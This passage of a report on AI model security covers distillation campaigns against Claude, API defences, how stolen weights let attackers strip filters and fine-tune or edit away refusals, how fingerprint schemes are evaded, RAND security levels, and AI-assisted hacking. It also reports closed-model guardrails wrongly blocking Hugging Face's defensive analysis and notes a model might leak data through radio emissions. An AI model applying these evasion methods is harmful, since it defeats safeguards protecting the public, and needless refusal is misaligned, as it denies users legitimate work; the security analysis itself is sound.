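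林 reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, defended learning by distillation in July but said that companies should answer for breaches of contract or privacy. It seems best to judge distillation separately from such breaches, as he does. Alibaba's alleged campaign did not take Claude's weights, so it was not theft of the model in the sense used here. Anthropic says the suppliers of such accounts open them under false names and pay with stolen cards, which is fraud whatever the buyer does with the answers. Sending customers' private documents to another company without telling them would wrong those customers, even if Anthropic had no objection.

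### Why permission can't settle it

A system that only checks permissions can't tell which requests belong to a distillation campaign, because nothing in a mathematics problem shows whether the sender is a student or a rival company that will train a model on the answer.

Database designers have faced this problem before. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a salary file that reveals only averages. A user who asks for the average salary of ten people, and then of nine of them, can calculate the tenth person's salary from two permitted answers. The system could record earlier queries and refuse the second one, but two users could each make one query and share the answers.

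It is even harder to tell when someone has learned too much from a language model. In the salary example, the system can check whether its answers reveal a specific secret, but someone copying a model's ability to write software acquires it gradually, through millions of answers that the company meant to give. The bandwidth caps that protect weights don't help either, because the copier wants the same answers that the service is meant to send out.

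Some companies that copy a model never query it themselves. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller of American models so that it could collect the customers' conversations. A programmer using such a reseller may have an honest purpose. Anthropic can refuse to serve the reseller, but it cannot withdraw permission from a company that only buys the transcripts.

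### Defences at the API

A company can make its model harder to copy by returning less information. This worked fairly well against the recovery of the last layer, which relied mainly on two optional features that few customers needed together. It is less effective against distillation because the answers that attackers train on are the product itself. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. With Fable 5.1, it also stopped new API accounts from changing the earlier parts of a conversation that contains encrypted reasoning, since attackers had used such changes to make Claude reveal that reasoning. Neither measure stops attackers from collecting the finished answers.

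Rate limits are useful against an attack that needs many queries from one account. Anthropic's figures show how much the campaigns differed in this respect:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3,000,000 | over 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |
| Zhipu, extraction of reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
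| Moonshot, customers' requests | nearly 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |

At its peak, Alibaba's average account sent a request every 100 seconds, day and night. Moonshot's average account sent about six a day, fewer than many office workers send, so no limit that ordinary users would tolerate would have stopped it. A limit of 13 requests a day per account would have forced Alibaba to run about 230,000 accounts on its busiest day, but it would also have driven away programmers who pay to use Claude all day. Limits mainly raise the number of accounts a copier needs, so their value depends on how hard it is to open more.

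Identity checks make new accounts harder to get. Anthropic can require users to verify who they are when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail. This should stop an operator who has only a disposable email address and a virtual payment card. The checks are less effective against stolen API keys, which belong to real customers who have already passed them, or against a reseller that registers in its own name. Strict checks also burden honest users, some of whom have good reasons not to hand over an identity document.

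The most promising defence is to look for accounts that act together, because banning one account achieves little when the operator has thousands. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs that the agencies recommend watching for, including round-the-clock use without normal human pauses, new subscriptions that reach their limit immediately, and coordinated behaviour across groups of accounts. Anthropic tries to trace such groups to an organisation so it can act against the whole campaign.

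Efforts to stop this copying have had mixed results so far. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second. In a letter of 10 June, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide. If Anthropic counted its September total of 151 million in the same way, at least 122 million of those exchanges came after 5 June. In that case, most of the copying took place after Anthropic had identified the campaign and complained to two senators about it. Anthropic says it has since disrupted the campaign, but Alibaba had already collected the answers to its earlier queries.

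Copiers can also switch to a less protected model. Anthropic says that Zhipu stopped trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills after safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. This was a success for Fable's safeguards in one subject, although the agencies say that Moonshot got a good deal of data from Fable 5. Zhipu's switch also shows why companies need to cooperate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about such attempts, but Anthropic thinks that American antitrust rules make this harder. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) is pessimistic about the whole effort.

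The agencies also suggest giving suspected copiers worse answers without telling them. A provider might vary the style of its answers, shorten the reasoning or switch the account to a weaker model. This could damage the copy and waste the copier's money. But the advisory says that the accused companies already test the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures. A provider that suspects the wrong account will also secretly give an honest customer worse answers, which a hospital or an engineering firm might act on. Help Net Security reports that the agencies would tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but ordinary customers also need to know which model they are using. When a provider is unsure whether an account is copying the model, it would be safer to refuse openly.

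Adding random noise to the model's outputs has a similar drawback. Differential privacy adds noise in a controlled way, and enough of it would prevent attacks like the one on the last layer. More noise gives better protection but less accurate answers, so this defence suits a service that returns probabilities better than one that sells careful reasoning.

### How much of this is ordinary security

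A defender of the access-control view could reply that most of these measures are ordinary abuse prevention. Banks check identities, ticket sellers limit purchases, and online shops look for groups of accounts that share a payment card. An experienced fraud team could handle much of the defence against distillation without understanding how a language model works. The thinking signatures also had a fairly conventional security flaw. On this view, distillation succeeds mainly because a company's fraud prevention is weak.

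The reply is right about the methods, but it changes the original claim. Access control allows or denies each request, and if the rules are correct and the system enforces them, an outsider can't read the weights file. Abuse prevention relies on estimating who is misusing a service after some of the misuse has happened, and it sometimes misses abusers or flags legitimate users. It can make copying slower and more expensive, but it can't protect a model's abilities as reliably as a good permission system protects a file.

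A fraud team also needs to know what to look for, which requires knowledge of machine learning. An attacker may need only 650 queries to copy a small logistic regression model completely, but the same number would reveal very little about a large language model. The two API features that exposed the last layer of OpenAI models looked harmless, and it took linear algebra to show that combining them was dangerous. A conventional security review could easily have approved both, since neither lets a customer open a file.

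## What a stolen copy does to the safeguards built into a model

Limiting, investigating and banning accounts helps prevent misuse of a model only while nobody outside the company can run it. The designers of many other defences against misuse also assumed that access control would hold and that attackers would have only black-box access. A thief with the weights has white-box access, which removes some of these defences and makes others much weaker.

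There was no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, so the best evidence of what a thief could do comes from models whose developers published the weights. Anyone who downloads such a model has what a thief would have. The comparison is imperfect because a developer who plans to publish a model can prepare it to resist tampering, and because the best closed models are more capable than the open ones.

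### Filters, monitoring and recall

Companies usually run filters, separate programs that check a model's prompts and answers for dangerous content, and keep records of use. In 2026 Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could have supported biological weapons development, and CBS News reports that it banned and reported the accounts. Anthropic could do this because the requests went through its own systems. Someone running a stolen copy would leave out the filters and records. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

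The developer can also no longer correct mistakes in a stolen copy. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, but it could not have done the same with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

In July 2026 British and American government institutes tested the open model Kimi K3 on hacking tasks, and its safeguards did not block any of this work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results:

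| Test | Leading American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for exploiting known browser flaws | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws that gave full control | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average progress through a simulated network attack | 28.5 of 32 steps | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

The institutes switched off the outer safeguards of the American models, which are closed, to measure the models' full abilities. A thief would run the models in much the same condition. The gap between the first two columns is therefore a rough measure of what a thief would gain over someone who downloads the best open model. The British institute had earlier estimated that gap at four to seven months, so the advantage would be large but probably short-lived.

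### Undoing refusal training

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. A stolen copy keeps this training because it is part of the weights, but whoever has the weights can undo it with a little more training or by editing them directly. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment that removed the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200 of computing. In tests reported in *RefusalGuard* (2026), retraining on ten harmful examples was enough to cause widespread failures.

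*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, most of them small, and scored the altered models' answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully and convincingly harmful). It counted only altered models that kept at least 90 per cent of their original score on a test of general knowledge. Every model had at least one such version that scored above 0.74. Size did not protect a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which reached 0.93 in a smaller trial.

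The condition about general knowledge matters because, without it, one model's accuracy on that test fell from 59 to 18 per cent. A model that inaccurate is of little use to a criminal, even if it never refuses a request.

*How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) reports similar results for a much larger model, with 320 billion parameters. Before it was edited, the model refused 92 to 100 per cent of the prompts in six of seven sets of harmful requests. Afterwards it refused 8 to 48 per cent across all seven. The edited model still refused some requests, but an attacker can rephrase a refused request as often as necessary.

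Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared five pairs of older and newer open models and found no consistent trend in how well they resisted edits meant to remove their refusals. With one family of editing methods, the newer models kept between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more of their refusals than the older ones. With another method, the range was 26 points less to 34 points more. Young gave every method the same limited search, so an attacker who searched longer might remove more refusals.

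Researchers have also tried to build models that withstand tampering. Of the ready-made defended models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the most effective lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12. But even before anyone attacked it, it scored only 0.18 on general knowledge, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary version. Casper and colleagues say that developers often report that their models resist thousands of steps of retraining, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

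Some attacks work without changing the weights. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the model gave harmful help in 0.3 per cent of cases when asked directly, but in up to 99.4 per cent when they used a simple trick. Closed models have similar weaknesses, and researchers have removed one such model's protections through a service that let customers retrain it. A company can correct a flaw or withdraw the service, but a thief can keep using a copy that still has the flaw.

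A company's safety tests may therefore be a poor guide to how a stolen copy will behave. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a worst-case assessment of an open model has to include malicious retraining. Casper and colleagues looked at ten of the most downloaded open model families of 2025 and found that only gpt-oss had reported such a test. A developer that can't rule out theft of its closed model should run one too.

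### Adversarial inputs and training data

An adversarial input is an input that an attacker has altered to make the model give a wrong output. To find one, the attacker needs to know how the output changes when each number in the input changes. An attacker who has the weights can calculate this for every input number at once with a single backward pass through the model, which takes only a few times as much computation as an ordinary prediction.

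An attacker without the weights can most simply make the same calculation by changing one number in the input at a time and querying the model again. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and high consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so each calculation would take 150,529 queries, including one for the unchanged picture. Better methods need far fewer queries, but these still cost money and leave records.

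Papernot argued in 2018 that keeping a model secret gives surprisingly little protection against adversarial inputs. An attacker can train a substitute on the model's answers and look for inputs that fool the substitute, many of which will also fool the original. Stealing the model therefore saves this attacker time and reduces the risk of discovery, but it weakens protection against adversarial inputs less than it weakens filters, which it removes completely.

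The weights also make it easier to learn about the training data. A model often assigns unusually high probabilities to text it was trained on. With the weights, an attacker can calculate these probabilities exactly for any text, whereas an API may return only finished answers. The attacker can also search for memorised passages without usage limits. A private copy that produces 10,000 tokens a second would generate 864 million a day, and the developer would see none of them.

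Unlike the other defences, differential privacy offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. In its strictest form, applied during training, it limits how much the finished weights can change anyone's estimate of the odds that a particular record was in the training data. Those odds can change by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a number the developer chooses, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, an attacker who has the weights and starts with an estimate of 50 per cent that the record was included can raise that estimate to at most 73 per cent.

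### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Retraining can easily remove a model's refusals because the knowledge behind them is still in the model. Researchers at Oxford, EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute therefore tried removing text about dangerous biology from the training data. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Filtered Data Stops Openly Available AI Models from Performing Dangerous Tasks*, they filtered out 8 to 9 per cent of the data and trained new models on the rest. These models did as well on standard tests as models trained on unfiltered data, and they withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the missing material.

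This protection survives theft much better than refusal training does, but it has limits. Casper and colleagues point out that a model without the knowledge can still answer dangerous questions if someone gives it a textbook or scientific paper. Filtering is also harder when the dangerous skill is close to a useful one. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the model, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the safety measures, and still did better than its predecessor.

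A company that sells a model for finding software flaws can't leave that skill out, so keeping the model's weights secret matters more.

### How openness helps defenders

Open weights also help people who are trying to prevent harm. Hugging Face wanted AI models to help it investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents. CBS News reports that the guardrails on closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, misclassified its analysis as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open models instead. Casper and colleagues write that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outside researchers study the safety of a model close to the best of its time.

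More than 70 companies signed a letter in July 2026 arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI signed, though they mostly sell closed models, and that Anthropic did not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought it at least as likely that open weights would make safeguards harder to develop. But SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) shows that Anthropic does not want to prohibit open weights.

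The evidence from Hugging Face is good, but it comes from a single case. It supports publishing some models but doesn't show that theft is harmless. A thief who keeps a stolen model private gets its abilities without the safeguards, while outside researchers and defenders get nothing. If the thief publishes the model, researchers and defenders can use it too, but they will have had no time to prepare for attacks that use it.

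### Watermarks and fingerprints

In *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Lederer, Mayer and Rauber (2023) distinguish watermarks, which identify a model's owner, from fingerprints, which differ for each recipient and so can also reveal whose copy leaked. They consider proof of ownership a weak form of protection because the owner must already suspect a copy and have some access to it. If a government uses a stolen model only on its own network, the owner cannot access the copy to test it.

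Some marks are patterns in the weights, so the owner needs the suspicious model's weights to check for them. Others are secret questions and answers, which the owner can test through a public service. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten schemes that use these question-and-answer pairs, which they call fingerprints. They assumed that the thief runs the model as a service and knows how the scheme works, but not the secret questions.

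In eight of the ten schemes, none of the owner's questions still identified the model. In the other two, 6 and 35 per cent did. The attacks succeeded because the thief controls the service and can block strange questions or alter answers that look like part of a fingerprint, and they left the models useful to ordinary customers. An owner can accept looser matches, but this increases the risk of accusing an innocent company.

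Even a 6 per cent success rate could be useful. If each question worked independently and an unrelated model almost never gave the secret answer, asking fifty questions would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one match. Asking more questions would not help with the eight schemes that failed completely.

A thief may also damage a watermark by accident. Casper and colleagues report that quantisation and retraining can make some watermarks undetectable, and thieves who compress the weights to smuggle them out may both quantise and retrain the model.

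Identification works best against someone with a reputation to lose. In 2024 the developers of Llama3-V withdrew the model after members of the public used its answers to show that it came from another group's model, which the developers had not credited. Mistral had watermarked its leaked model, Miqu, but VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Mistral's chief executive only suggested that the person who posted it "might consider attribution". The files were still online when the article appeared. A court might have ordered their removal from that site, but not from the computers of everyone who had downloaded them.

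### Models that need a secret key

Lederer and colleagues also describe models that work properly only for someone with a secret key. For example, the owner can train an image model on pictures scrambled in a secret way, so that it gives poor answers to anyone who can't scramble new pictures the same way. This could prevent misuse, whereas a watermark can only help prove it afterwards.

The thief will notice the lock immediately, because the model works badly, and can then try to remove it. Lederer and colleagues report that researchers have broken some of these locking schemes, as they have broken watermarks. Locked weights still contain much of what the model learned, so further training may restore its abilities. If the file is properly encrypted, a thief without the key can't retrain the model.

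The owner's service also needs the key to answer customers, so an intruder who controls the whole server can take both the key and the weights. A lock is more useful against someone who can read only the accelerator's memory, where ordinary encryption no longer protects the weights, provided the key is stored elsewhere. The owner could also tie the model to particular secure hardware, but Casper and colleagues expect this to be practical only in niche uses.

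### Was secrecy ever a sound defence?

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design, a security mechanism should not depend on attackers being ignorant of how it works. Papernot applies this to machine learning and warns that attackers may later gain access to the internals of a black-box model, because an insider leaks it or someone reverse-engineers a device that contains it. On this view, if a safeguard fails once the weights leak, the theft has exposed a weakness that was already there.

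A defender of secret weights can reply that the weights are what the company is protecting, like the money in a safe. The principle calls for publishing only the safe's design. A company can publish exactly how it restricts access, encrypts files and approves copies, and still keep its weights confidential.

A company protects a model's weights from theft, but when it relies on refusal training to stop a determined criminal, the secrecy of the weights also becomes part of the safeguard. Saltzer and Schroeder allowed protection mechanisms to depend on secrets, but they meant keys and passwords. Weights are harder to protect because they are enormous and every server that runs the model needs them. A company can also replace a stolen password in minutes, but replacing stolen weights means training another model, and the thief can keep using the old one.

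## How much security is enough, and how companies measure up

A company can't take back stolen weights, so it has to decide beforehand how well to protect them. That depends on which attackers it wants to keep out. A locked server room stops a burglar, but not a technician with a key or an intelligence service that has recruited the technician. Calling a model "secure" therefore tells people very little without saying which kinds of attacker it is secure against.

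### Five kinds of attacker

RAND therefore starts with the attackers. Its 2024 study ranks hacking operations in five categories, based on their funding, skill, number of people, infrastructure and any access they already have to the target. Attackers in each category can do everything that those below them can. The security levels, SL1 to SL5, match these categories, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

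| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same trick on everyone | Modern cloud services, login with a second factor | not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews | not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that hinder copying, a programme against insider threats | 2 |
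| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Limits built into hardware, confidential computing | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, very few trusted suppliers | 8 |

The layers in the last column matter because a single defence may fail. If each layer had a 30 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, two layers would both fail 9 per cent of the time, four would all fail less than 1 per cent of the time, and eight would all fail about once in 15,000 attempts. Real layers are less independent because they often share staff, suppliers and login systems.

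RAND assessed which attackers could carry out the attack that each measure prevents, then put the measure in the lowest security level where that attack was feasible. Probably only states could carry out eight of its 38 attacks, so a company needs defences against those only from SL4 upwards. RAND also consulted its experts about how the measures in each level work together.

Even the highest security levels are not expected to stop every attack by a leading state. SL4 should stop most operations of a kind that such states can run more than 100 times a year. A company at SL3 has no assurance of stopping these operations. SL5 concerns the handful of operations to which a leading state gives top priority, and RAND says only that one could "plausibly" claim an SL5 system would stop most of them. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* compares this attacker to 1,000 people with skills years ahead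 of public knowledge, who spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation.

A company's security level also depends on its weakest area, so a laboratory with an excellent network but careless hiring still has a low level. According to RAND, extra spending on software security doesn't make up for neglecting bribery or break-ins, because each is a separate route to the weights.

RAND does not say which level a given model needs. A model no better than those anyone can download needs little protection, since a thief would gain almost nothing. But a model that could help someone build a biological weapon might need more protection than any company can provide. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

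### What the 2026 catalogues add

RAND's original SL3 was a list of recommended measures. In August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* turned it into a catalogue of 262 controls against organised crime and insiders. The controls address 31 attacks that these groups could feasibly carry out, close to the 30 that remain on the 2024 list after excluding the eight only states could manage. RAND designed the controls so that a company could phase them in over six to 12 months.

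RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls published by NIST, the American standards agency. A hospital or a tax office could use the same catalogue. This supports the view that protecting weights from criminals and insiders is mostly ordinary security, but the number 262 is weak evidence for it, because anyone who starts from a general catalogue will get mostly general controls.

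Nearly all the measures in RAND's 2024 outline of SL3 would suit any company with a valuable secret. The category on the resilience of the model itself adds two that are specific to models: detecting hostile inputs, and limiting how many queries someone can make with one set of credentials. Building interfaces that researchers can use without copying the weights also takes knowledge of machine learning.

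The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also adapts NIST's catalogue. Its first draft, published in March 2026, has 43 controls, far fewer than the SL3 catalogue, because it covers only what a company has to start years in advance, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. A company would also need most of the controls in existing government standards. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group that wrote it, wants AI laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

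Much of the draft comes from intelligence agencies' security practices. Companies would build rooms to the specifications that American agencies use for highly classified material, with shielding against stray radio signals and double doors that stop one person from slipping in behind another. Two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Data sent between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the data. At least ten of the 43 controls mainly require the company to follow an existing NIST guide to supply chains.

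Other parts of the draft are specific to AI, such as the cap on data leaving a weight enclave. The draft also requires accelerators that can block access by their host server, encrypt everything they send one another and run only signed code. Current chips don't fully meet these requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell, for example, relies on a protected processor outside the accelerator to isolate its memory. Companies would have to ask chip makers for these features during chip design, since nobody can add them afterwards.

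Signed code can still leak data. An attacker might combine individually authorised operations in a way that moves weights out of the accelerator, and according to the draft, current hardware has no mechanism to prevent this. One of its suggestions is to allow only fixed bundles of operations that engineers have checked separately and in combination. A company could do this without the chip maker's help, though the setup might be complicated.

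The draft also treats training data as a possible means of attack. Text, pictures and code from outside would stay in a separate area while software checked them for content intended to corrupt or manipulate a model, and a person would review suspicious items. The draft says nobody can yet screen data reliably against a capable attacker. It also counts AI models among the possible insiders. One reason it gives for shielding individual racks is that an advanced model might learn to send messages through its hardware's radio emissions.

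Ordinary practice at most companies therefore ends at about SL3. Few firms outside the defence industry build shielded rooms or investigate their employees as an intelligence agency would. But these methods are decades old and have little to do with machine learning. The new technical problems, such as screening training data and checking combinations of permitted operations, make up a smaller part of SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a similar pattern in their levels for protecting algorithmic ideas, where the lower levels mostly extend controls that companies already use and the higher ones require isolated systems and buildings.

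Vetting staff may limit companies more than technology does. Under the draft, staff would fill in a form modelled on the one for American security clearances, and those with the most sensitive access would be rechecked every 13 months. But a private company can consult only the sources the law allows. The draft leaves open whether any company could reach SL5 without the government's help.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

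In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a proposal for new institutions to govern AI, said that no company met SL3. By mid-2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* described the leading companies' security as "broadly equivalent" to SL3.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters, in a summary carried by Daily Sabah, attributed the rating to two people familiar with the matter and said it could not verify this. The Free Press Journal (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that neither company is "even fully at Rand SL-3".

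These judgements suggest that security has improved since 2025, but they are weak evidence of a trend because different people made them in different ways. "Broadly equivalent" and "not fully" could describe the same company. RAND says its 2024 benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and it has set no pass mark, so if a company had 250 of the 262 controls, one assessor might put it at SL3 and another just below.

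The press accounts don't identify who carried out the assessments, or when. Outsiders also can't check other details that matter: whether the assessors used RAND's list from 2024 or the longer one from August 2026, whether they included the companies' rented data centres, and whether they tried to break in or only read the companies' policies.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its security could not stop sophisticated insiders or government hackers using advanced techniques, according to The Free Press Journal. It also said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level of security. The admission is good evidence, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness. The claim about competitors is less convincing, because it makes Anthropic look better and the company can't easily inspect their systems.

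The same report describes a failure that a security level would not measure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. RAND's levels grade the protection of weights, so a company could have a high rating even if people used its best model without authorisation.

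Anthropic publishes part of the evidence. Its February 2026 risk report has a section on the security of its weights that lists notable controls, but Anthropic blacked out even the title of the appendix before that section. The company says it removes text that could increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. An internal review team and some outside reviewers can read the removed text, and Anthropic asks the outside reviewers whether the cuts are justified. This is a reasonable compromise, since a full account of a company's weaknesses would help thieves, but it means the public has to rely on reviewers who can't reveal what they read.

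Neither company disputed the rating in its published replies to the Financial Times story. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), Anthropic said that stopping advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment and cooperation with the government, and OpenAI said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. In ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli report on the story, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of its development computers. ynet also says that nothing in the story suggests that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

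Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* examines what two leading companies had promised in 2025. Google DeepMind planned to reach SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass deaths. OpenAI had not committed to a specific benchmark, even for models that made chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo helped write RAND's security levels and may be inclined to judge companies by them. The plans also show only what each company was willing to be held to, and its actual security may have been better.

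### What law and guidance require

Nevo gives two reasons why companies will spend too little on security if governments leave the decision to them. A company bears only part of the harm from a theft, and one that spends heavily falls behind competitors that don't.

As a hypothetical example of the first problem, suppose a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion, and that spending $200 million on extra security would cut the chance of a theft from 10 to 5 per cent. The company would reduce its own expected loss by only $50 million, so it would save money by doing nothing. But the total expected loss, including everyone else's, would fall by $550 million, far more than the security would cost. Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

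Current rules require less than that. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers, but the law doesn't set a level of protection. A developer with fairly modest security could probably comply by describing it accurately and keeping to it. The law also requires developers to report unauthorised access to weights if it results in death or injury, so they might not have to report a theft that caused no such harm.

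The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to RAND's approach. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security have to state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. They don't have to promise protection against the most capable states. The code makes an exception for models less capable than one whose weights are already public. Signing is voluntary, but it is a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful models, and the European Commission can enforce that duty from August 2026.

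American federal guidance is unfinished. NIST is preparing overlays that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system, and plans one for AI developers. The latest draft on the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, is a January 2026 outline for predictive AI, such as a system that estimates credit risk. The page was renamed in October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST says that when the overlays are ready, organisations may use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they find relevant.

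### When the attacker has an AI model

RAND's categories depend partly on how many people an attacker has and how much money they can spend. AI models change how much an attacker can do with a given staff and budget. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to attack technology companies and government agencies. People did as little as 10 to 20 per cent of the work, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025).

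At that rate, ten people could do the work of 50 to 100. This estimate is optimistic for the attackers, since it assumes the model works as well as a person and that a lack of labour was limiting them. But Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) also concludes that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources.

A test by the British government's AI Security Institute suggests that models can now supply skill as well as labour. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The network was well protected, and the institute had not deliberately left a way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute had first seen a model defeat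 its small, weakly defended network only that April.

The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, a mistake in the set-up gave them extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. A real company has people and software looking for intruders, and RAND's higher levels depend heavily on this monitoring. The test therefore shows that the models can find and exploit weaknesses cheaply, but not that they could steal weights from a company that is watching for attacks. An ordinary criminal would also have to get round the safeguards or find an equally capable model without them.

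RAND's definitions can still apply despite this change, but its labels are becoming misleading. RAND wrote that a name such as "cybercrime syndicates" is only an example of who might belong to a category, and that the description of abilities takes precedence. If a syndicate with good AI models can now do what only state hackers could do in 2024, it belongs in a higher category. SL3 may no longer stop it, so a company could become less secure against criminals even if it kept all its defences.

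Even with AI, a syndicate lacks some of a state's advantages. A state can intercept a delivery of servers, protect its hackers from prosecution and use access it has built up over decades. AI helps most with digital attacks, such as finding software flaws and using stolen passwords. RAND's experts agreed most closely about those attacks in 2024, which made their scores for them look the most reliable, but those scores may now be the most out of date.

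Some defences will also become outdated faster than others. A company that relies on unknown software flaws being rare and expensive will be exposed if a model can find them cheaply. Hardware limits on outgoing data and guards who search people for storage devices keep working however sophisticated the attacker's software is. This is a good reason to introduce some SL4 and SL5 measures early, even at a company that worries mainly about criminals.

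Defenders can use AI too, as OpenAI says it does. Nevo expects attackers to benefit sooner, because a defender has to test a new tool and get approval before installing it on important systems, while an attacker can try it immediately. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that the leading models may now rival some of the best-resourced hackers, whom the companies' security is not designed to stop. Anyone who stole such a model could use it to break into another company.

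### Criticism of the levels

The levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about defending against the most capable attackers. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but argued about the details of SL3. Beyond SL3, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND knew of the leaks at Meta and Mistral, but these could not resolve the disagreement because neither is known to have involved state hackers.

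Withstanding a realistic attack would be much better evidence that a company is secure than a favourable rating. At SL3, RAND already recommends that companies hire elite outside testers and give them access to designs and code. Nevo proposes that American intelligence and military hackers attack important AI systems every three months, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and the credentials of real employees. But the government might hesitate to reveal its best methods, and foreign companies might not want the CIA to test them.

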